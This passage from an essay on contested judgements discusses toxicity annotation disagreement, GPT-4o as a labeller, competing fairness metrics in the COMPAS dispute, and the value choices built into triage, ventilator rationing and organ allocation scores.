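Zhang and colleagues divide disagreement about toxicity into reducible and irreducible parts. Only the reducible part shrinks as raters get more context, time or expertise. This is a good way to plan an experiment, but sorting actual disagreements into the two kinds takes some work.

Schouten and colleagues showed annotators Reddit comments in six languages, along with the surrounding conversations, and asked whether each comment might come across as toxic and, if so, what it implied about whom. Even with this context, kappa on the toxicity question averaged 0.42. The English annotators then reviewed 47 comments where they had agreed about toxicity but had often disagreed about what the comment implied. They corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining differences by cause.

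Many of the annotators' differing answers were compatible. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, one user wrote that other people were calling the disaster God's punishment. The user doubted this, but hoped that Turks would believe it and turn away from religious dictatorship. One annotator took the main implication to be that Muslim Turks had been harmed, another that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and the third that his government had. All three accepted all three readings as right. Depending on the question, annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments. Once the researchers stopped counting errors and compatible answers as disagreement, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, the annotators disagreed but accepted that the others' interpretations were defensible.

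So a good part of the disagreement behind a low kappa isn't conflict. The study can't show how much of the disagreement over toxicity itself is harmless in this way, because it excluded every comment whose toxicity the annotators disagreed about. The annotators were also experts judging their own disagreements, and colleagues may judge one another's readings more kindly than strangers would.

### Language models as annotators

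Having three people label each comment is expensive, and Schouten and colleagues used human annotators only for the test set of just under 3,000 comments. They labelled the 125,000 training comments with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already two years old. Models like it are cheap and can run without breaks, so a team can label more comments with them than any panel of annotators could.

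Before people labelled the threads, the researchers also used GPT-4o to select the toxic ones, about 10%, so that the dataset would not be mostly harmless. They expected it to miss few toxic threads because earlier studies had found that such models tend to overestimate toxicity. But their prompt asked whether a comment was "hate speech", while the human labellers were asked about anything that might seem toxic, polarizing or negative toward somebody. Threads that were cruel without attacking anyone's identity may therefore never have reached the labellers. As with Kumar and colleagues' use of Perspective, filtering by a model's interpretation of the target had already limited what people could disagree about.

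Each label gives only GPT-4o's reading of a comment, so the dataset contains no minority judgments. Schouten and colleagues trained a smaller model on these labels, and it kept much of GPT-4o's performance at a fraction of the cost. It presumably also kept GPT-4o's standard for toxicity, which OpenAI's training had shaped and nobody on the project had written down.

Newer language models can follow a long moderation policy much more closely than older ones, which is an advantage for prescriptive labelling. But even if a model applies Ines's rules without error, its labels still depend on her choices about what the rules should be. If the team instead prompts the model to judge comments without her rules, it may label the Ohio woman's case the same way a thousand times in a row. Kappa would then be close to 1, but that consistency would give the team no more reason to think that Paul is wrong.

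## Fairness and its competing formal definitions

Few annotators could turn their own standard of toxicity into a formula, but researchers have written many formulas for fairness, and anyone with the right data can calculate whether a system satisfies them. These formulas have not ended the argument about fairness. In the best-known dispute in the field, each side had a precise definition and calculated correctly, which suggests that vagueness is not the main reason people disagree about contested words.

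The dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants, and the company that sold it denied this.

### The main definitions

Suppose a tool gives each defendant a score *S*, and officials label him "high risk" if *S* is above a threshold *t*. Let *Y* be 1 if he reoffends and 0 if he doesn't, and let *R* be his group, *a* or *b*. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses roughly this setup to state the common definitions of fairness.

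Under *calibration*, a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups. For every score *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = *b*)

*Predictive parity* applies the same idea to the label. Among people labelled high risk, the same share must reoffend in both groups:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *t*, *R* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *t*, *R* = *b*)

The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of people above the threshold who turn out to have the predicted outcome. Predictive parity requires this share to be equal across groups. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the people above the threshold in one group may have higher scores on average than those in another.

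*Equal error rates* means that people who behave alike run the same risk of a wrong label. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people labelled high risk among those who don't reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share labelled low risk among those who do. Both must match:

P(*S* > *t* | *Y* = 0, *R* = *a*) = P(*S* > *t* | *Y* = 0, *R* = *b*)

P(*S* ≤ *t* | *Y* = 1, *R* = *a*) = P(*S* ≤ *t* | *Y* = 1, *R* = *b*)

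*Demographic parity* ignores what people go on to do. It requires only that officials label the same share of each group:

P(*S* > *t* | *R* = *a*) = P(*S* > *t* | *R* = *b*)

Predictive parity and equal error rates are calculated over different sets of people, though they sound similar. To check predictive parity, an analyst counts how many of the people labelled high risk reoffended. To check the false positive rate, she counts how many of the people who didn't reoffend were labelled high risk.

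### Why they conflict

Take a group of *N* people in which a fraction *p*, the *base rate*, reoffend. There are *pN* reoffenders, and the tool misses a share FNR of them, so the number it correctly labels high risk is

TP = *pN*(1 − FNR)

PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of people wrongly labelled. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

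There are (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend. Dividing FP by that number gives the identity in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except *p* / (1 − *p*), so their false positive rates must differ. With 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the numbers are:

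| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| PPV | 350 / 500 = 70% | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| FPR | 150 / 500 = 30% | 90 / 700 = 12.9% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get the label as an innocent member of group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups.

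Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% would match group A's, but 210 people in group B would then receive the label wrongly and 210 correctly. The label would be correct 50% of the time in group B and 70% of the time in group A, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's group. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 12.9% instead could keep the label equally reliable in both groups, but by the identity, the tool would then have to miss 70% of the reoffenders in group A while still missing only 30% in group B.

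Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. The first of their three conditions is a slightly stronger form of calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. The second is that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

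The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average for people who do. Then

*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, and therefore *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does *p* / (1 − *p*), and the equation can then hold for both groups only if prediction is perfect, with *y* = 1 and *x* = 0.

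Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can be nearly met only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge estimating risks. The exception for equal base rates has limited appeal, because the easiest way to meet all three conditions is then to give everyone the same average score, which gives the judge no information about individuals.

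### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS calls scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters treated everything above that as higher risk. Their counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

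| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, while white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black ones to have been labelled low risk. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It based its defence on predictive parity (roughly the second row), since the label was about as reliable for black defendants as for white ones.

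Both calculations use the same four counts for each group, and both are correct. Under the identity, COMPAS also had little room to satisfy both sides. If its PPV and FNR had been the same for white defendants as for black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%, still 17 percentage points below the black rate. Chouldechova also found substantial imbalance at a cutoff of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cutoff that some critics thought was too low.

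In its reply to the company, ProPublica noted that the product's customers are mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants, especially those wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge needs to know how much to trust a high-risk label, while a defendant who won't reoffend is more interested in his chance of getting the label anyway. Chouldechova calculated the effect of such errors under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty and everybody else a shorter one. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between black and white defendants equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If the label added ten months, black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who don't.

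The data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the way ProPublica built its two-year dataset inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the base rates and PPVs in the table, but correcting it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Such an error is easy to admit once found, and admitting it barely changes the argument about fairness.

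### Constructs and operationalisations

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses an idea from the social sciences to explain why fairness has competing formal definitions. A *construct* is something researchers care about but can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. To measure it, they need an *operationalisation*, a model that links the construct to things they can observe, such as income. Every operationalisation relies on assumptions. Income alone, for example, is a poor measure of socioeconomic status because it understates the status of a rich artist who earns little.

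Some disputes are about whether a measure fits a concept that everyone understands in the same way. School districts in the United States, for example, have used models based on students' test scores to rate teachers. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He did not improve that much in a year under any theory of good teaching, so the measure was wrong.

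COMPAS has a similar problem because it predicts arrests rather than crimes. Some people commit crimes and are never arrested, and some are arrested for crimes they didn't commit. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and the tool's predictions reproduce it. This also matters for the theorems, because unequal base rates make the definitions conflict.

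Even with a perfect record of who committed which crimes, an imperfect tool would still fail one definition or the other unless the true base rates turned out to be equal, and ProPublica and Northpointe could continue their dispute. Jacobs and Wallach therefore claim that debates over fairness metrics, which appear to be about operationalisation, are really about rival theories of fairness. One theory requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it, while another requires that black and white defendants suffer comparable errors. In Rawls's terms, these are rival conceptions of one concept, and each has its own metric. Choosing between them means choosing between values, and Jacobs and Wallach object that doing so in mathematics hides the choice from the people it will affect most.

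*Individual fairness* is the requirement to treat similar people similarly. Hardly anyone would reject it, but people can disagree about who counts as similar. Suppose two defendants have the same number of arrests, but one grew up on a street that the police patrolled every night. The definition doesn't settle whether they are similar. Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues, who proposed it, suggested using the best available measure of similarity as agreed upon by society. Jacobs and Wallach reply that this hides how hard it is to reach such an agreement and test it.

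Their claim is slightly too strong if it covers every argument about metrics. For instance, whether a score of 5 should count as higher risk is partly a question about how courts use the tool. They also cite millennia of disagreement as evidence that fairness is contested. That argument is open to Ball's objection that past disagreement, however long, does not show that disagreement must continue. For COMPAS, though, they seem to be right, because better measurement would not have settled which row of the table the parties should look at.

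### Fairness across disciplines

Some of the confusion arises because different fields use the word "fairness" differently. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) surveyed these uses in *This Thing Called Fairness*. Lawyers often mean fair procedure, such as whether a defendant can see and challenge the evidence against him. Philosophers have tied fairness to virtues, duties, consequences or the terms of a social contract. Social scientists look at institutions and power, and some object to treating race as a variable that an analyst can remove from a dataset. In mathematics, one classic problem is dividing a cake between two people so that neither prefers the other's share, which they can do by having one cut and the other choose.

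The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous. To a computer scientist it is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, so asking whether it is fair means asking about its scores. Many scholars in other fields use the word for the whole arrangement, including the people who operate it. The difference matters a great deal for risk assessment tools, which legislatures adopted partly to limit judges' biases. Angèle Christin, a sociologist who interviewed people in the courts, found probation officers who adjusted the inputs until they got the score they thought a defendant deserved, and a senior judge who said he didn't look at the numbers. If a judge ignores the score, its calibration is little evidence of whether the defendant was treated fairly.

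A lawyer who calls the procedure unfair and a statistician who calls the scores fair may therefore both be right, because they mean different things by fairness. Mulligan and colleagues designed a list of questions to clarify such differences, including what fairness is meant to deliver, to whom, and where the boundary of the system lies. Applying the questions to COMPAS clears up much of the confusion, but the parties still disagree about what fairness should deliver, and their demands can't all be met.

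They advise treating the formulas "not as specifications of fairness" but as criteria that it may be unreasonable to violate. This fits how people use them. A large gap in false positive rates is a reason to investigate a tool, even for someone who doesn't think the gap is unfair in itself.

### Is it only a trade-off?

A sceptic could accept the mathematics but deny that it shows anything about the concept of fairness. Engineers can't build a bridge that is both the lightest and the strongest, but that doesn't mean people dispute what a bridge is. Perhaps fairness has several parts that we can't have all at once.

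The theorems show only that certain equations have no common solution. Kleinberg and colleagues say they aren't recommending how to handle conflicts between the definitions. If everyone agreed on the parts of fairness and how much each counts, developers would have a single weighted specification, and finding the best tool would be a technical problem.

People don't agree on the weights, however, and some give one of the parts no weight at all. Northpointe denied that its tool was racially biased, rather than conceding that it had given up some fairness to get reliable labels. Gallie described the same kind of dispute among his bowling teams, which rank the parts of a complex achievement differently and defend their rankings with reasons. The formulas conflict, so people must choose between them, and the dispute over fairness is about how to choose. Where base rates are equal, people with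 different theories may never find out that they disagree.

Technical methods can slightly narrow the choice between fairness definitions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with equalising either false positive or false negative rates between groups, but not both, so somebody still has to decide which error matters more.

### Can context or law pick the metric?

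Context does rule out some metrics. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime, and she drops it from her analysis. The choice of metric also depends on the consequences of a label. American federal courts use a different tool to decide which offenders should get extra help to avoid reoffending. A false positive there may mean that someone gets help they didn't need, which is a much smaller wrong than jail.

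In Broward County, both sides were considering the same context, pre-trial decisions. Even within criminal justice, there is conflicting advice about which errors are worse. Mulligan and colleagues cite Blackstone's principle that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer, and take it to favour release. Chouldechova cites estimates, from settings where these tools are of interest, that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. The formula for the dog owner's benefit of the doubt converts these ratios into the minimum probability for labelling someone high risk. That minimum is about 91% under Blackstone's principle, 28% if a false negative costs 2.6 times as much as a false positive, and about 6% if it costs 15 times as much.

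The law can bind people who disagree about fairness, but its own requirements may conflict. American law forbids *disparate treatment*, such as refusing credit because an applicant is unmarried. In some areas it also forbids *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on a protected group without a good enough reason. A county that wanted equal false positive rates could set a higher threshold for black defendants, but it would then be treating people differently by race. Mulligan and colleagues report a suggestion by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley that repairing a disparity in impact may inherently require a disparity in treatment.

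Judges also dispute what equality before the law means. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed a law school to consider race in order to admit a diverse class, while Justice Thomas argued that the Constitution's equal protection clause forbids it. In 2023 the Court adopted a position close to Thomas's. Universities had to follow the law after each ruling, but it is very hard to believe that fairness itself changed in between. A legislature could likewise stipulate a fairness metric that lenders must meet. This would be useful, but people who preferred another metric would still have their reasons.

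### Mistaken definitions

Perhaps the dispute survives only because people keep bad definitions in play. All of the formulas are certainly bad as complete definitions, since silly systems can satisfy them:

- A firm accepts 80% of male applicants after reading their files, and accepts women by a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. Mulligan and colleagues use this example against demographic parity, which the firm satisfies.
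- A tool gives everyone the average risk of their racial group and ignores everything else. It is perfectly calibrated within each group.
- A court labels defendants high risk by tossing a coin. Everybody's error rate is 50%, whatever their group.

Passing one of these tests is therefore not enough to certify a system as fair. Each formula might still state one of several conditions that a fair system must meet. But the theorems imply that if predictive parity and equal error rates are both necessary, then in nearly every realistic case with unequal base rates, no way of labelling people high risk is fair, including leaving the decision to a judge. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject one of the two conditions or allow exceptions to it.

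One could argue that the condition to give up is equal error rates. If a tool treats every individual alike and uses one threshold, the group with more people just above it will tend to have more false positives, even though race has not influenced anyone's label. On this view, the gap reflects the make-up of the group, not unfair treatment. Critics reply that innocent members of that group still go to jail more often than innocent people elsewhere, and that a statistical explanation is little consolation to them. Both sides understand the statistics. A moral argument might one day show that one of them is wrong, but checking the formulas more carefully or stating either view more fully won't produce that argument.

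### Fairness in generative models

COMPAS makes one prediction per person, which can be checked two years later. Most of the definitions above have no obvious counterpart for *generative* models, which write text or draw pictures. If a user asks for a picture of an engineer and the model draws a man, no later event will show that the picture was a false positive.

Researchers have responded with more metrics. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, cite a survey that found 15 based on generated content alone. Some count how often a model pairs a word like "engineer" with "he" or "she". Others change "she" to "he" in the prompt and compare the answers, or look for words on a list of slurs and stereotypes. Truong and colleagues think developers often go straight from a loose idea of fairness to a metric without saying what the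 metric is supposed to capture, and they propose settling three things beforehand. These are the harm or benefit at stake, the *morally arbitrary* factors that shouldn't affect who gets it, and the *morally decisive* factors that may. The requirement they then use is

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

Here *F* is the distribution of the harm or benefit *b*, *s* and *s*′ are any two values of the arbitrary factors, and *d* is the decisive factor. People with the same decisive factor must have the same prospects, whatever their race or sex.

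The formula is helpful partly because it shows that the old dispute is now about what to put in its three places. In the COMPAS case, with a low-risk label as the benefit and race as the arbitrary factor, the formula amounts to equal error rates if the decisive factor is whether a person goes on to reoffend, and to demographic parity if nothing counts as decisive. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't resolve disagreements about those choices, and say that developers should discuss them with domain experts and the communities affected.

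Suppose four out of five engineers in a country are men, and an image model asked for a hundred engineers draws eighty men and twenty women. One person thinks this is fair because it is accurate. Another thinks half the pictures should show women, so that girls see themselves in them, and that copying the present imbalance helps to keep it going. Even if the two agree about the count, the census and the likely effect on the girls, the developer still has to decide what the model should draw.

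## Medical triage, where prediction and priority are mixed

*Triage* means sorting patients by how soon they get treatment, or whether they get it at all. Unlike the maker of an image model, a hospital can often check these judgements against what happens next. If a nurse sends a man with chest pain back to the waiting room and his heart stops an hour later, she underestimated the danger. A team that wants a model to triage patients "appropriately" might therefore hope to label old cases by their outcomes, much as one can label photographs of chicks from the grown birds.

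Outcomes can test only part of a triage decision. Whether a patient will get worse, and how much treatment would help him, are questions of fact, even if nobody knows the answers at the time. A nurse may also sense that somebody looks ill, from his colour or the way he sits, before she has measured anything, and outcomes can test this tacit knowledge too. But no outcome shows who should go first when two people need the only free room, or how many serious cases a hospital may miss to keep beds free for others. Those questions are normative, and the nurse answers them together with the factual ones in a single verdict.

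### Acuity scales

Emergency departments use an *acuity scale*, a set of categories from most to least urgent. On the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately. Level 2 is for those who shouldn't wait because they are at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. The nurse assigns everyone else a level based on how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, they are likely to need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5, so these levels predict the hospital's work more than the patient's danger. Notes to the scale's fourth version describe a high-risk patient as one to whom the nurse would give her last open bed, which defines urgency in terms of priority.

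Trained staff apply the scale fairly consistently. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals rated 30 written cases with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, far above the 0.18 to 0.29 that Ross and colleagues found for hate speech. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between nurses and an expert physician. Weighted kappa counts wide disagreements more heavily than near misses. In the common quadratic version, a one-level difference on a five-level scale counts a sixteenth as much as confusing level 1 with level 5. The same paper cites an early Boston study in which researchers and nurses chose the same level 77% of the time and neighbouring levels another 22%.

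Nurses rating written cases don't see the patient, so they miss most of what they could notice but not put into words. As with a detailed hate speech policy, high agreement among the nurses shows only that they have learned the scale.

Researchers can also test the scale against outcomes, usually death soon afterwards or admission to intensive care, according to *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025). A woman with a kidney stone may be in agony but in no danger of dying. The ESI allows a nurse to put her at level 2, and a study that used those outcomes would count this as a false alarm, although few people would object to seeing her quickly. A patient who was in danger may avoid both outcomes because the nurse rushed him to treatment, and the study would count him as a false alarm too.

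### Undertriage and overtriage

Trauma surgeons have set numerical limits on the triage errors they will tolerate. Small hospitals must decide which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for severe injuries. *Undertriage* is the share of patients with moderate to severe injuries whom doctors don't transfer. *Overtriage* is the share of transferred patients whose injuries are minor. The American College of Surgeons recommends undertriage below 5% and accepts overtriage of up to 50%, according to *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* (Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues, 2012).

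Suppose 100 badly injured people reach a region's small hospitals in a year. To meet the benchmarks, doctors must transfer at least 95 of them, and they may transfer 95 people with minor injuries as well. A needless transfer uses money, an ambulance and a trauma bed, while a missed injury may be fatal. The benchmarks don't specify exactly how to weigh one against the other. But when doctors make as many needless transfers as the benchmarks allow, the average transferred patient has only a 50% chance of being badly hurt, so some must have a chance well below that. By the formula for the dog owner's benefit of the doubt, transferring those patients makes sense only if a missed injury is worse than a needless transfer.

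The two percentages also depend on how many of the injured patients are badly hurt. If half are, a doctor who transfers everyone will miss no serious injuries and have an overtriage rate of 50%, which is just acceptable. If one in ten is, the same policy gives a rate of 90%. A region that copies the benchmarks without looking at its own patients may therefore be adopting a different trade-off from the one the surgeons intended.

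### One bed and three patients

In trauma care there is usually a bed somewhere, and the argument is over the cost of using it. When there aren't enough beds, treating one patient means refusing another. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and three patients who need it, and suppose everybody accepts these predictions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
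| Chance of survival with the bed | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Gain in chance of survival | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Further years of life, if the patient survives | 50 | 12 | 20 |
| Expected years of life gained | 20 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

A doctor who wants to save the most lives gives the bed to B. Over 100 such choices, this would save 60 more people than leaving the bed empty, compared with 40 for choosing A and 28 for choosing C. A doctor who wants to save the most years of life chooses A, whose expected gain in years is nearly three times B's. A doctor who believes in treating the sickest first gives the bed to C, who will almost certainly die without it.

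All three doctors have the facts about the patients right. The first can say that B's life matters as much to B as A's does to A, however many years B has left. The second can reply that dying at 30 is a greater loss than dying at 75. The third can argue that nobody should be left to a nearly certain death because treating others would do more good. A fourth doctor might draw lots, reasoning that each patient has an equal claim to treatment.

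Better predictions can still end some arguments between people with different values, by showing that their rules pick the same patient. If tests showed that A had only 15 years to live, her expected gain would fall to 6 years, and the first two doctors would both choose B. They disagree only if she can expect to live more than 18 years.

### Rationing ventilators

In spring 2020, American hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found that 26 states had published guidelines for rationing them among adults. Fifteen used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores how badly a patient's organs are failing. Eleven states excluded some patients outright, such as people with severe dementia or cancer that had spread, while Colorado, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania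 advised against such exclusions. Four states gave priority to pregnant patients, and three to health care workers or other key workers. Six used age to break ties, five suggested first come, first served, and New York used a lottery.

The same patient could receive different priority in different states. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a condition likely to kill within a year, who would have had intermediate priority in Pennsylvania and high priority in New York. New York based priority only on whether the patient would survive the present illness, while Pennsylvania also counted conditions that shorten life afterwards.

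None of the 26 guidelines mentioned any completed test of its rules. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, applied two guidelines to the records of 40,439 admissions to American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015, all of patients who had received a ventilator. One was New York's. The other, by Douglas White and Bernard Lo, gave points for organ failure and for conditions that shorten life. (White and Lo later revised it after critics said that it broke laws against discrimination.)

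New York's guideline put 3,612 admissions in the lowest priority group, while White and Lo's put 1,738 there, but both put only 655 of the same admissions there. The guidelines agreed about 90% of the time on whether an admission belonged in the lowest group, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20 because both guidelines placed most admissions outside that group. About 2,000 admissions, or 5% of the total, had the highest priority under one guideline and the lowest under the other.

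In New York's lowest-priority group, 39% of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 56% in White and Lo's. New York's guideline was therefore better at finding people who were likely to die soon, which was its purpose. White and Lo also cared about survival years later, which the hospital records didn't show, so the comparison doesn't prove that their rule was worse. Under both guidelines, many patients in the lowest-priority group lived because they got a ventilator that the guideline might have denied them.

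Some of the differences were technical. New York's published table had no category for a SOFA score of exactly 7, so the researchers had to choose one. When they calculated SOFA from a patient's worst readings on the first day instead of the first readings, 60% of the scores changed, and New York's lowest group grew from 8.9% to 11.3% of admissions. The choice of which blood test to use would have determined whether some patients kept their ventilators, even though nobody holds a moral view about it.

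### How lungs got their weights

The rules for donated lungs in the United States state their values as numbers. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting lists, scores every candidate from 0 to 100 for each donor. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the formula:

score = sum over all attributes of (weight × rating)

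A rating runs from 0 to 1 and describes the candidate, for example how soon she is likely to die without a transplant. A weight is the same for everybody and sets how much the attribute counts. The point of this design, as the policy strategist James Alcorn explained in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, was to "distinguish clinical decisions from ethical ones" and let the community decide what each was worth. (UNOS is the non-profit organisation that he worked for.)

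The weights can determine who comes first. Suppose A, B and C needed lungs, and the score used only the chance of dying without treatment and the chance of surviving with it. B would score 0.80 whatever the weights, because both of her ratings are 0.80. C would score 0.98*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on urgency, so he would rank above B if *w* were more than about 0.74. A would never come first, because the score ignores how many years she has left.

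UNOS first worked out the weights implied by the old rules, which sorted candidates into groups by distance and blood type. To do this, its researchers fitted a score to thousands of past rankings, a method called revealed preference analysis. Distance from the donor carried 81% of the weight, and Alcorn recalled that many people were shocked. The figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from comparing a candidate next door with one 4,415 nautical miles away, but distance still had the most weight over shorter ranges.

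UNOS then asked people what the weights should be. In Alcorn (2020), *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, 196 people, most of them transplant professionals or patients, compared attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). With only two attributes, a rating of 3 would give weights of 75% and 25%. The old score for medical priority had counted urgency twice as heavily as survival after transplant. Members of the general public nearly reversed this, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%, while transplant hospital staff gave 56% and 44%. People who recover organs from donors ranked a candidate's own past organ donation as the most important attribute, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

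The lung committee did the same exercise, and OPTN (2021) listed its results with several alternatives for simulation, including one that gave 40% to efficient placement. The weights that the network finally adopted match neither group's answers:

| Weight (%) | Community, 2020 | Committee, 2021 | Adopted, 2023 | In force, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
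| Biology that makes a match hard | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Elicitation gave the committee a starting point, but someone still had to choose. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. He also found that, on many comparisons, preferences varied widely within each group but averaged out to moderate ones. An average near the middle may describe a community split between two extremes.

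Values also enter through the ratings, where they are harder to see. For urgency, the formula is

rating = (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

where *d* is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Somebody with 30 days gets a rating of 0.76 and somebody with 180 days gets 0.17. A straight line would have given 0.92 and 0.51. The designers chose the curve to magnify differences among the most urgent candidates. Survival after transplant has the same weight as urgency and a straight-line rating over five years, so one can calculate the exchange rate. Having 30 days instead of 180 is worth about 2.9 extra years of life after a transplant. With a straight line for urgency it would have been worth about 2.1 years. A committee that argued only about the weights would have missed this.

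In November 2025 the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, cutting the other weights in proportion. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that too many lungs were going to people out of turn, and that shorter distances should make it easier to follow the list. Being right next to the donor is now worth about 64% of the urgency scale, up from 40%. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, which campaigns against the change, the lung committee had voted unanimously to leave the weights alone. The board's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025) records that allocation out of turn had already fallen close to its level before the 2023 scheme, and that the short timetable had limited the modelling.

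This quarrel is partly about facts, such as whether the new weights will cause more deaths on the waiting list. It is also about how many such deaths, if any, are acceptable for the sake of an orderly system, and about who has the authority to decide. Separating clinical from ethical decisions made the change easy to see and to attack. That is an advantage over the old rules, where the weight on distance had gone unnoticed for years.

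### British livers and the five-year horizon

The United Kingdom allocates most donated livers by predicted benefit. Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre then chose a patient by need. Under the national scheme that followed, a computer estimates each patient's survival with and without the liver on offer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) give the rule as

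transplant benefit = utility − need

where utility is expected survival after the transplant and need is expected survival without it. The calculation uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplant didn't decline. But TechInformed reported that patients aged 26 to 39, who used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, now wait over 200 days longer. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* argues that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. Attia and colleagues found that the scheme also rarely selected patients with liver cancer in its first three years.

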